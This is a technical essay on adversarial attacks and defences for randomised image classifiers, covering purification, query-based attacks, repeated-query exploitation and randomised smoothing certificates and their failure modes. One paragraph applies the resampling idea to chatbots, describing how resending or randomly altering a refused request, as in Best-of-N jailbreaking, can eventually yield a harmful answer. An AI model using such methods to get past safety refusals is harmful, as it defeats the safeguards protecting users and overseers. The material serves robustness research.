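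Du, Hill and colleagues trained a new model with the same structure but a smooth activation function. Under BPDA, its accuracy was 49.80%, close to the 53.5% they measured when they retested the original. Under the full gradient, its accuracy fell to 6.08%. This does not refute the original model's 54.90%, because the smooth model is a different network. But the two models scored similarly under the weaker attack, so the smooth model's collapse under the stronger one is a good reason to doubt the original's robustness. An obvious next test would be to run the original on images made to attack the smooth model.

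### The averaged classifier and lucky draws

All of the errors so far made a defence look too strong. Randomness can also make it look too weak. Hill and colleagues point out that a random classifier sometimes gets an image wrong by chance, and that a tester can mistake this for a successful attack. They argue that the proper target is the averaged classifier

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[f(T(x))\right],$$

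where T is the random purification and f gives the classifier's scores. F contains no randomness, so an image either fools it or does not. Nobody can compute the average exactly, but more draws bring the estimate as close as anyone likes. With about ten draws, Hill and colleagues found many images whose label changed from one estimate to the next. With about 150, the same images consistently received the right label. Evaluations at the time used between one draw and about 30, and they wanted attackers to use enough draws for a stable answer before declaring success.

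The problem grows with the number of images an attack tries. Suppose it produces 100 candidates, tests each with a single draw and stops at the first error. If each candidate fools the model in 5% of draws, the chance of at least one apparent success is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. But the averaged classifier may be right on all 100, and the model would classify the winning candidate correctly in 95% of further draws. A PGD attack that checks the label after each of its 100 steps has much the same problem. Even an unaltered photograph that the model misclassifies in 5% of draws would almost certainly be counted as a successful attack after 100 tests.

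Du and colleagues therefore separate running an attack from measuring whether it succeeded. Their framework saves one image from each attack, purifies it again with fresh noise, and averages the scores over 50 draws of that noise. They applied the same procedure to examples from DiffAttack, which had reported lower robust accuracy for DiffPure than Nie and colleagues did. The table also includes a related defence whose diffusion model works in discrete steps.

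| Attack and defence | Accuracy as first reported | One fresh draw | Average of 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack on DiffPure | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| DiffAttack on the discrete version | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% |
| MEFA on DiffPure | n/a | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| MEFA on the discrete version | n/a | 40.20% | 35.29% |

Averaging has opposite effects on the two attacks because, like a majority vote, it mostly cancels errors that occur on a minority of draws and confirms those that occur on most. The DiffAttack examples must include many images that fool the classifier only occasionally, and the MEFA examples must include more images that usually fool it.

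Lucky draws may not explain the whole rise in the DiffAttack rows. The original figures are consistent with a sample of 64 images (30 out of 64 is 46.88%), which alone gives a standard error of about six points. Du and colleagues also say they fixed problems in earlier implementations, and they were comparing a rival attack with their own. Comparing one fresh draw with 50 is cleaner, because both columns use the same saved images.

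They also measured how much chance affects a single test. Three trials on the same 60 images gave robust accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one draw per image, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50 draws. More draws reduced the variation between trials but could not correct for the choice of images. Robust accuracy was about 15 points higher on these 60 images than on the full set of 510 under the same type of attack.

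The averaged classifier should be tested only if the defender uses it. With the energy-based model, averaging 150 runs of 1,500 steps takes 225,000 updates per picture. A defender who avoids this computation by classifying from a single run cannot claim the averaged classifier's robustness. The candidate that works 5% of the time is a weakness in such a system, because an attacker can keep resubmitting it.

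### Robustness from oscillators

Researchers still use the old DiffPure figures as a benchmark. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) claim to beat them with a network that does not purify its input. Its units are oscillators, small vectors that rotate and pull on their neighbours over several rounds, which is supposed to bring a disturbed unit back into alignment. In the main version, each oscillator starts in a random state, so the classifier is stochastic. The team first trains the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify images.

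On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% robust accuracy against AutoAttack's "random" mode with 20 draws. They compare the robust accuracy with 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for Lee and Kim's defence, both measured with AutoAttack. Under PGD, Lee and Kim had already found only 51.13% for DiffPure and 55.82% for their own defence. AutoAttack's random mode is also a doubtful test here. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Nie and colleagues had found cases where it was weaker than the standard mode, and uses PGD with exact gradients instead.

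Habibi and colleagues did run further checks:

- PGD with five draws per step and five restarts left 79.80% after 10 steps and 76.10% after 100, so on this network it was not much stronger than AutoAttack.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 81.81%. They take this as a good sign, since an attack without gradients should do worse if the gradients are useful. But such attacks tend to do badly against random models anyway.
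- PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and then shown to the oscillator network left 70.59%.

The last figure undermines the headline result because it shows that robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, below even the outdated figure for DiffPure. As with random pruning, an attack that did not account for the defence lowered accuracy more than the attacks that used the network's own gradients, which suggests that those gradients are masked. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

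The random starting states are probably not what stops the attacks. A version with fixed starting states, trained with slightly different settings, kept 76.81% robust accuracy. The number of dimensions in which each oscillator rotates matters far more. Going from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. The attack code can evidently break this kind of network, so either two-dimensional oscillators really resist perturbations or they make the gradient much less useful. The network's own developers ran all of these tests. The version with fixed starting states would be easier for an outsider to attack, since it gives the same answer every time.

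## Attackers who can ask the model again

The attacks described so far mostly use the model's gradients. Many attackers can't compute gradients and can only send inputs and read the answers, but they can do this many times. If the model returns scores, they can build an adversarial example by trial and error, averaging repeated answers to reduce the noise. If the model's answers vary randomly, they can also resend the same input until the model returns a wrong label.

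### Trial and error with scores

Square Attack, which dates from 2020, works by random search. It tracks the margin, which is the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score:

$$J(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x).$$

The margin is positive while the classifier is right. At each step, the attack changes a square patch of the image within the perturbation budget, sends the result to the model and computes the new margin. It keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested the attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 12.75/255, where it succeeded on 100% of the images after an average of 115 queries.

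Noise makes an attack discard some useful changes and keep some harmful ones. Suppose a change lowers the true margin by 0.01, and every answer contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.071, so the attack keeps this change only 56% of the time, and it keeps a change that raises the margin by the same amount 44% of the time. An attack that stores the margin of its current image instead of measuring it again can also get stuck. If noise makes the stored margin much too low, the attack rejects real improvements because their measured margins are higher. This helps explain why Carlini and colleagues found that attacks without gradients did badly against random models.

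The random noise defence, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, is designed to cause such errors by adding slight Gaussian noise to every input. Dashtbani and colleagues tested it on the same network with up to 10,000 queries per image. With a noise level of 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 89.8%, and the network lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy. At 0.02, the success rate was 79.0% and the network lost 3.4 points of clean accuracy.

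The attacker can respond with a gradient-free version of EOT, which queries the model k times on each image and averages the scores. This divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$ and multiplies the number of queries by k. In the example above, the attack makes the right decision 67% of the time with ten queries per image and 92% of the time with 100. If the noise is twice as large, the attacker needs four times as many queries to reduce it to the same level.

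Averaging did not help in an early test. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added Gaussian noise to a network's output probabilities. They attacked it with ZOO, which estimates the gradient one pixel at a time from the loss L at two nearby images:

$$g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ changes only pixel i, and h is a small step. An attacker with access to the network's gradients defeated the defence by averaging up to 100 answers, but the same averaging did not improve ZOO's success rate.

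The division by 2h explains much of this. If h is 0.001 and the noise in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimate of the slope has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging 100 answers at each point only reduces this to 0.7, which can still hide the slope for a single pixel. ZOO's loss also takes the logarithm of the noisy probabilities, which biases the estimate, as Khan and colleagues point out. An attacker can shrink that bias by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Changing many pixels at once by a larger amount, as Square Attack does, gives a larger difference to measure.

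### Random logit scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed their own defence, which leaves the input unchanged and multiplies the network's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, by a random number m. Each query gets a new m from a uniform distribution, for example between 0.5 and 10. Because m is positive, the label with the highest score stays the same, so the defence does not lower accuracy. The margin the attacker sees varies with m.

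They compared it with three older defences, which add noise to the input, the logits or an inner layer's features. The table shows Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 when the attacker averages k answers per image.

| Defence | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
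| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Logit noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

The tests up to k = 10 used 2,000 images and at most 1,000 steps, so the attacker's total number of queries grew with k. Random logit scaling did best throughout, but averaging 25 answers doubled the attack's success rate against the wide range. The last two columns come from a separate test on 1,000 images, which may account for part of the jump after k = 10. Success against the older defences fell between k = 25 and k = 100, probably because averaging used up the queries. A limit of 10,000 queries leaves only 100 steps at k = 100. (The paper gives 500 steps for that case, which would take 50,000 queries, so the actual limit is unclear.)

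Small gaps between defences in these tests mean little, because the same settings give different success rates on different sets of images. For the range from 0.5 to 10, with 10,000 queries and no averaging, three tables in the paper list success rates of 56.4%, 59.9% and 69.3%.

Dashtbani and colleagues say that a wider range of m forces the attacker to average more answers. But m varies about as much relative to its mean in both ranges, with a standard deviation of 52% of the mean in the narrow range and 58% in the wide one. If the attack works with probabilities, rounding is a more likely reason that the attacker needs more answers. When the two highest logits differ by 2, any m above about 9 makes the top probability round to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the attacker then learns nothing from the margin beyond the label. In the wide range, more than 99% of draws are that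 large. An average of ten answers therefore includes a useful one about 8% of the time, and an average of 100 includes one a little over half the time.

An attacker who knows the defence may not need to average at all. The logarithm of the ratio of two reported probabilities is m times the difference between their logits, so dividing one such logarithm by another cancels m:

$$\frac{\log(p_1/p_2)}{\log(p_1/p_3)} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

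Here p is a reported probability, z is the corresponding true logit, and the numbers refer to the labels in order of score. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the result is 0.5 whatever m is. It falls to zero as the runner-up's logit approaches the true label's, so Square Attack could minimise it instead of the margin. If m is so large that the probabilities are lost to rounding, the attacker can query the model again until a smaller m comes up. This attack follows from the defence's formula, but Dashtbani and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack on their defence, averaging.

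They also report that doubling the queries from 5,000 to 10,000 raised the attack's success rate by only about two percentage points, which they take as a sign of genuine robustness. But the defence never changes a label, so every adversarial example for the undefended network also fools the defended one. Without the defence, Square Attack found such an example for every image, so the search must be getting stuck, perhaps on a fluke score. The defence also has no effect on adversarial examples made on a substitute network, or on attackers who read only the label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge the weakness against label-only attacks, but note that these need thousands of queries where Square Attack needs dozens.

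### PendulumAttack and fixed distortions

Some defences distort the scores without randomness, so averaging repeated queries does not help. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, uses a fixed rule that makes the reported margin rise over some stretches while the true margin falls. Square Attack then rejects useful changes and stalls. Dashtbani and colleagues introduced PendulumAttack to deal with this. After a set number of failed steps in a row, it switches to keeping only the changes that raise the reported margin. When those fail too, it switches back.

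On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded against AAA on 45.8% of images. PendulumAttack succeeded on 74.9% when it reversed after five failures and on 81.4% when it reversed after ten. With the ten-failure setting, its successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for Square Attack.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, had used the same tactic against AAA earlier that year and designed a defence to withstand it. Their defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ. For a true margin L in an interval that starts at b, it reports one of two values:

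$$b + h\tau + (1-h)(L-b) \quad\text{or}\quad b + h\tau - h(L-b).$$

As the true margin falls, the upper value falls and the lower value rises. Each interval is divided into narrow bands that alternate between the two values, so the attacker soon sees both. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 5 appears as 5.3 or 0.3, and a true margin of 1 appears as 2.5 or 1.5. An attacker who has just seen 0.3 will reject the image with the true margin of 1, although it is much closer to fooling the model.

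Fu and colleagues considered choosing between the two values at random but decided against it, because an attacker could send the same image until both values had appeared and then minimise the upper one. If the two values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, although Fu and colleagues calculate five. They tested the fixed version on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under three versions of Square Attack. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, to escape dead ends.

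| Defence | Ordinary | Reversing | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Random noise defence, 0.01 | 46.4% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| AAA, wave-shaped | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| AAA, straight lines | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing lowered the accuracy of Dashed Line Defense the most, but it is a poor attack. It left 58.1% accuracy on the network with no defence, so the 60.9% for Dashed Line Defense is only a loose upper limit on its robust accuracy. None of the variants averaged repeated answers, the obvious way to attack the random noise defence.

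The formulas for Dashed Line Defense also suggest a much stronger attack. Within each interval, the lower value is at most b + hτ and the upper value is at least that, so an attacker who knows τ and h can tell which formula produced an answer and solve it for the true margin, L. If b + hτ is 1.8, a report of 0.3 is a lower value, and L is (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 5. A report of 5.3 is an upper value, and (5.3 − 1.8)/0.7 also gives 5. One query reveals the true margin, so Square Attack can proceed as if there were no defence. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack. The defence depends on keeping τ and h secret, and an attacker may be able to estimate both from the jumps in the reported margins.

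Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also reject randomness as a defence, though one of them helped invent random logit scaling. They argue that averaging repeated answers removes the variation between them but not a fixed bias. For each query, their Gradient Confusion Defense distorts the probabilities so that the top label stays the same but the margin appears to fall in a misleading direction.

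Javeri and colleagues tested three defences on an ImageNet transformer with two adaptive versions of Square Attack, one that averages ten answers and one called PendulumAttack. Averaging worked better against random logit scaling, with a success rate of 36.2%, and PendulumAttack worked better against AAA, with 40.5%. PendulumAttack also worked better against their own new defence, with 30.1%, but ordinary Square Attack had reached 33.8% against it on the same network, so neither adaptation seems to have helped. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence gives the same answer every time. They tested no attack designed for their own defence.

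The measurements of direction also suggest that a better attack may be possible. Along the path of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent direction differed from the true one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average. For a small random change, the chance of misjudging whether it helps the attack is roughly that angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15%. An attacker who is right 85% of the time should still make progress. Yet successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, out of 1,000 allowed, so the search probably stalls early for some other reason.

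### Sending the same input until it works

An attacker facing a random classifier can succeed without improving the input at all. If each independent draw mislabels the input with probability p, the chance of at least one error in k tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 tries and 99.4% after 100, and the attacker needs 20 tries on average. The attacker can also combine the two uses of repeated queries. A search that first raises p to 30% reduces the average to between three and four tries.

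Accuracy on a single draw does not measure how exposed a classifier is to an attacker who can try again. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate. One always gets the same 10% of images wrong, so it is still 90% accurate after any number of tries. The other mislabels each image on a random 10% of draws, so only about 35% of images are labelled correctly on all of ten tries.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect in a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to n copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the network, split the answers into groups of n, and computed how often the vote was wrong. They compared this with a deterministic version that uses the same noise for every query. As the number of tries grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the deterministic version's at every n, including n = 100, the value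 used in the original version of the defence. The extra errors came from chance, since they did not optimise the images.

They argue that defenders should therefore avoid randomness where they can. Their proof compares a random classifier with one that draws its random values once and keeps them. If the attacker has one try, the two have the same accuracy on average, and with more tries only the random one gets worse. The paper states this result for each input, but it holds only on average over inputs and draws. A classifier with fixed values may get a particular image wrong every time, while a random one would sometimes get it right.

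### Robustness without fresh noise

Fixing the noise would not be worthwhile if it made the classifier easier to attack with gradients. Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against random and fixed versions of three defences. With about five or more noisy copies, the random and fixed majority votes were equally robust. A defence that adds noise to the image and then repairs it with an energy-based model was nearly as robust with fixed noise as with random noise.

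The difference was larger for DiffPure, the diffusion defence, which kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise at the start of each purification and 67% with the same noise every time. With two alternating noise patterns it kept 83%, and with three it matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising itself.

The result with three patterns also suggests that the attack was weak. An attacker who knows there are only three patterns can average their gradients exactly at every step. If the attack instead used one draw per step, it followed the gradient for only one pattern at a time and kept switching between patterns. The rise from 67% to 88% may then mostly reflect this weakness in the attack, which would fit DiffPure's much lower accuracy under later attacks.

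A fixed version also allows tests that noise would spoil. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space of images around an input, try every point on a grid within it, and then run PGD in the same slice. If the grid search finds errors that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. On an undefended network, the grid search found 98% of the images known to be vulnerable, while PGD found 92% in one run and 100% with 20 restarts. On a network with k-winners-take-all, which is deterministic but has masked gradients, the grid search found 95%, while PGD found 63% in one run and 91% with 20 restarts. The test covers only a tiny part of the space, so it can expose masking but can't show that a classifier is robust.

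Determinism has drawbacks. An adversarial example that works once against a fixed classifier will work every time, for anyone who has a copy. The majority-vote defence loses its mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows the noise in advance. The defender also has to use the same noise for all inputs. Computing the noise from the input would give identical images the same answer, but an attacker could change one pixel slightly to get new noise and so another try. A defender whose noise comes from an analog chip has no random seed to fix.

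### When another try is costly

An attacker with disposable accounts can easily test many images against an upload filter, but has far fewer chances to fool a face-recognition gate with a guard beside it. If the system locks the attacker out after three failures, an input with a p = 5% chance of success on each try has only a 14% chance of succeeding before the lockout.

The risk of being caught can matter as much as a fixed limit. If each failure exposes the attacker with probability d, the chance of succeeding before exposure is

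$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}.$$

For p = 5%, this is 34% when d is 10% and about 10% when d is 50%. A defender who can watch for repeated or nearly identical queries therefore benefits more from randomness than one who can't.

Voting also increases the number of tries an attacker needs when an input rarely fools the model. If an input fools 5% of independent draws, it fools a majority of five draws only about 0.12% of the time, so the attacker needs about 860 tries on average instead of 20. The defender has to run the model five times per answer. But an input that fools 40% of draws still fools 32% of such votes, and above 50%, voting makes the attack more likely to succeed.

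Chatbots raise the same problem because language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution. A model that refuses a forbidden request on most tries may comply on another, and the formula for k tries applies if the attacker resends the same text. Always choosing the most likely word removes this randomness, but the attacker can still reword the request. Best-of-N jailbreaking, a method from 2024, automates this by sending randomly altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer.

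## Randomised smoothing: noise that comes with a proof

The robustness claims for the defences so far rest on failed attacks, so a better attack can refute them. Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but it comes with a proof that no perturbation shorter than a known distance changes the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a stronger guarantee than two earlier proofs, and most later work builds on its version.

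### The certified radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. The smoothed classifier g is the ideal form of this vote, with unlimited draws:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\left(f(x+\eta)=c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

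Let p be the probability of the winning label, and suppose it is more than one half. Then g gives the same label to every image x + δ for which

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If σ is 0.5 and f answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies, then R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 allows every value to change by just under 3/255. Changing every value by the usual 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74.

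To see why the formula holds, picture the noisy copies of x as a cloud around x. The noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud, moved by δ. We know only that f answers "cat" on 90% of the first cloud. Suppose an opponent may redesign f, keeping that 90%, to make "cat" as rare as possible in the moved cloud. The best plan is to put the other 10% as far as possible in the direction of δ, where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics makes this step exact.)

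Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. For 90% of the original cloud to lie on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 0.64 from x. If the cloud moves by less than that, its centre is still on the "cat" side, and so is more than half of the cloud. In general, the share of "cat" answers after the move is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right),$$

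which is 75% for a perturbation of length 0.3. Any real network does at least as well as the worst case, so the proof works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone.

EOT cannot defeat this certificate, because the theorem is about the classifier's behaviour over all the noise and covers every δ shorter than R, including any that EOT finds. Attacks can succeed beyond R. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples for 17% of images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R, as cited in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023).

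### What it costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to count how often it comes up. From that count they compute a lower bound on p that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and use it in the formula for R. The table shows the radius for σ = 0.5, calculated with their method.

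| Draws | R if 90% give the same label | R if all give the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

Certifying a large radius takes many draws because even if all n draws give the same class, they only show that p is probably close to 1. Certifying one image with 100,000 draws took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Classifying without a certificate is much faster. With 100 draws it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 draws that fell to 1%.

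Smoothing also lowers accuracy, even though the base classifier is trained on noisy images. These are the ImageNet results, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given distance. Unlike the robust accuracies earlier, it is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, apart from a small chance of sampling error. But the perturbations it covers are small. A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all the values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes each by about a third of one pixel level. The guarantee covers larger changes if they are confined to a few pixels. For example, a distance of 1.0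 allows 100 pixels to change by 25 levels in one colour channel each.

The certificate applies to g, but a deployed system only estimates g by voting over a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns a label other than g's at most 0.1% of the time. An attacker who can resubmit an image 1,000 times could still have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one label that differs from g's. An attacker can also look for a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier often declines to answer.

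### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs four things:

- The noise is Gaussian, with the same known σ for the original image and the altered one.
- The noise is added to the input, so that changing the input simply moves the cloud.
- The draws are independent, and the base classifier's answer does not depend on earlier runs. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million runs and another afterwards. Testing it early would produce a false certificate.
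- The computer's arithmetic is close enough to exact arithmetic.

The base classifier may itself be random, which matters for analog chips.

### Tampering with the noise

Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the random number generator. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noise draws per image, and first replaced the Gaussian noise with other distributions. Uniform noise inflated the certified radius by more than half on 35% of the images it was measured on, but it also made most of the classifier's correct answers wrong, which a defender would notice. Taking the absolute value of Gaussian noise, so that it only brightens pixels, inflated the radius by more than half on 28% of images and left most correct answers unchanged.

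They then hid the change inside PCG64, NumPy's default random number generator. PCG64 produces 64-bit numbers, and NumPy uses one of the bits to choose the sign of each Gaussian value. Forcing that bit to give a positive sign inflated one image's certified radius by a factor of 81. The factor is this large because the image's true radius was small. At these settings, no certified radius can exceed 0.80, so the true radius was at most 0.01.

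Forcing the sign less often is harder to detect, as is moving some of the values closer to zero. In its mildest version, the sign attack inflated the radius by up to 18 times, and by more than half on 9% of images. The mildest version of the other attack inflated it by up to 6 times, and by more than half on 7% of images. A standard suite of randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, detected both attacks when run on a million bits at a time. But NIST's minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits, and the pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000. A test of whether 5,000 values looked Gaussian detected the sign attack but not the other one.

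### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Voráček and Hein used this rounding to build a classifier with a false certificate. It takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, noisy copies of 210/255 almost always pass the test, because rounding has already removed the digits that would cause a mismatch. Noisy copies of 0 pass 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the point 0, only 0.82 away, is labelled 0.

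The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier that sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes. Its certified accuracy is 100% at a radius of 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They designed these classifiers to fail, and warn that a company could do the same to pass a safety inspection. They propose a corrected procedure that takes hardly any longer for images. On the ordinary image classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the uncorrected ones.

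Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked classifiers that were not designed to fail. The effect of rounding is clear in their tests on linear classifiers, where the exact radius is easy to compute. One handwritten digit had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, but a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 changed its label. When they computed upper and lower limits for every step of the calculation and used the lower limit as the radius, their attack on random linear classifiers stopped working.

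Their results for smoothing are harder to interpret. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and tried 1,000 slightly different perturbations per image, all within the certified radius. The table shows how often at least one perturbation changed the label.

| Noise σ | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
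| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Taking more draws doesn't make the computer round more accurately, so rounding is unlikely to explain why the success rate falls so much from 100 draws to 10,000. Lucky draws explain it better. Near the edge of the certified radius, the right label may win only slightly more than half of the noisy copies, and a vote among 100 copies then often goes the wrong way. The attack needed one such vote in 1,000. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the certificate's chance of error.

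### Analog noise and the four conditions

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) lists the sources of built-in noise in analog chips as errors in programming and reading the weights, circuit noise, rounding at the converters, and slow drift of the stored weights. None of these is Gaussian noise on the input, so the standard randomised smoothing certificate does not cover them.

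Noise on the outputs of the first layer comes closest. Suppose the layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and adds independent Gaussian noise, with known standard deviation s, to every output. Changing the input by δ moves the outputs by at most ‖W‖‖δ‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The same proof then applies to the outputs and gives a radius of

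$$R = \frac{s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|W\|}.$$

With s = 0.5, p = 0.9 and ‖W‖ = 4, the radius is 0.16. So analog noise can in principle provide a certificate, if the noise is Gaussian and does not depend on the input.

Noise in the weights breaks that condition. If every weight has independent noise with standard deviation t, the noise in each output has standard deviation t‖x‖ for an input x, so brightening an image by 2% also makes the noise 2% larger. This can matter a great deal when there are many outputs. Suppose a layer has 3,072 outputs and a classifier returns "cat" whenever the total squared noise is below a threshold, set so that this happens 90% of the time. With 2% more noise, it returns "cat" only about 39% of the time, even before counting the change in the image itself. The proof has to cover the worst case, including classifiers like this one, even though no sensible network works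 this way. A certificate for noisy weights would therefore need a different formula that accounts for the change in noise level.

Drift is a problem because the defender estimates p at one time and relies on it later. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes analog hardware noise that changes over time, for example with temperature. A certificate would stop being valid as the chip changed, and the chip might change noticeably during the 100,000 runs needed to compute it. Programming errors do not help either, because they stay the same from run to run.

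The defender also has to measure the noise distribution. Dahiya and colleagues explain that this is difficult even for hardware built to produce random numbers, because its distribution can depend on surroundings the designer doesn't control and a fault may go unnoticed. The tampered generator that passed their test of 5,000 values shows that noise can look Gaussian and still give false radii.

A defender can avoid most of these problems by adding Gaussian noise to the image digitally and then running the base classifier on the chip. The theorem allows a random base classifier, so the certificate holds as long as the chip's behaviour stays the same and its runs are independent. All of the certified radius then comes from the added noise. The chip's own noise is not part of σ, and it usually makes the winning label less frequent, which shrinks R.

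### Certificates from quantum noise

Researchers have derived certificates from hardware noise for quantum computers. Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, used depolarising noise, which with some probability q replaces the computer's state with a completely random one. The classifier measures the final state many times, and the score of a label is the probability of measuring it. With K possible labels, the noise changes a score y to

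$$\tilde{y} = \frac{q}{K} + (1-q)\,y.$$

For two labels, Du, Hsieh and colleagues prove that no change to the input state smaller than τ alters the answer if

$$\frac{\tilde{y}_{\text{top}}}{\tilde{y}_{\text{other}}} > \left(1 + \frac{2(1-q)\,\tau}{q}\right)^2.$$

Here τ is the trace distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how well the best possible measurement could distinguish two states. The right-hand side falls as q rises, so they conclude that more noise gives more robustness. They tested this by simulating a classifier that distinguishes two species of iris. For one flower, the top score was 58.92% without noise and 54.46% with q = 0.5. The ratio of the noisy scores was 1.20, and certifying the answer against a change of τ = 0.02 requires a ratio of only 1.08, so it was certified. With q = 0.1, the ratio was 1.38 but the required ratio was 1.85, so the answer was not certified.

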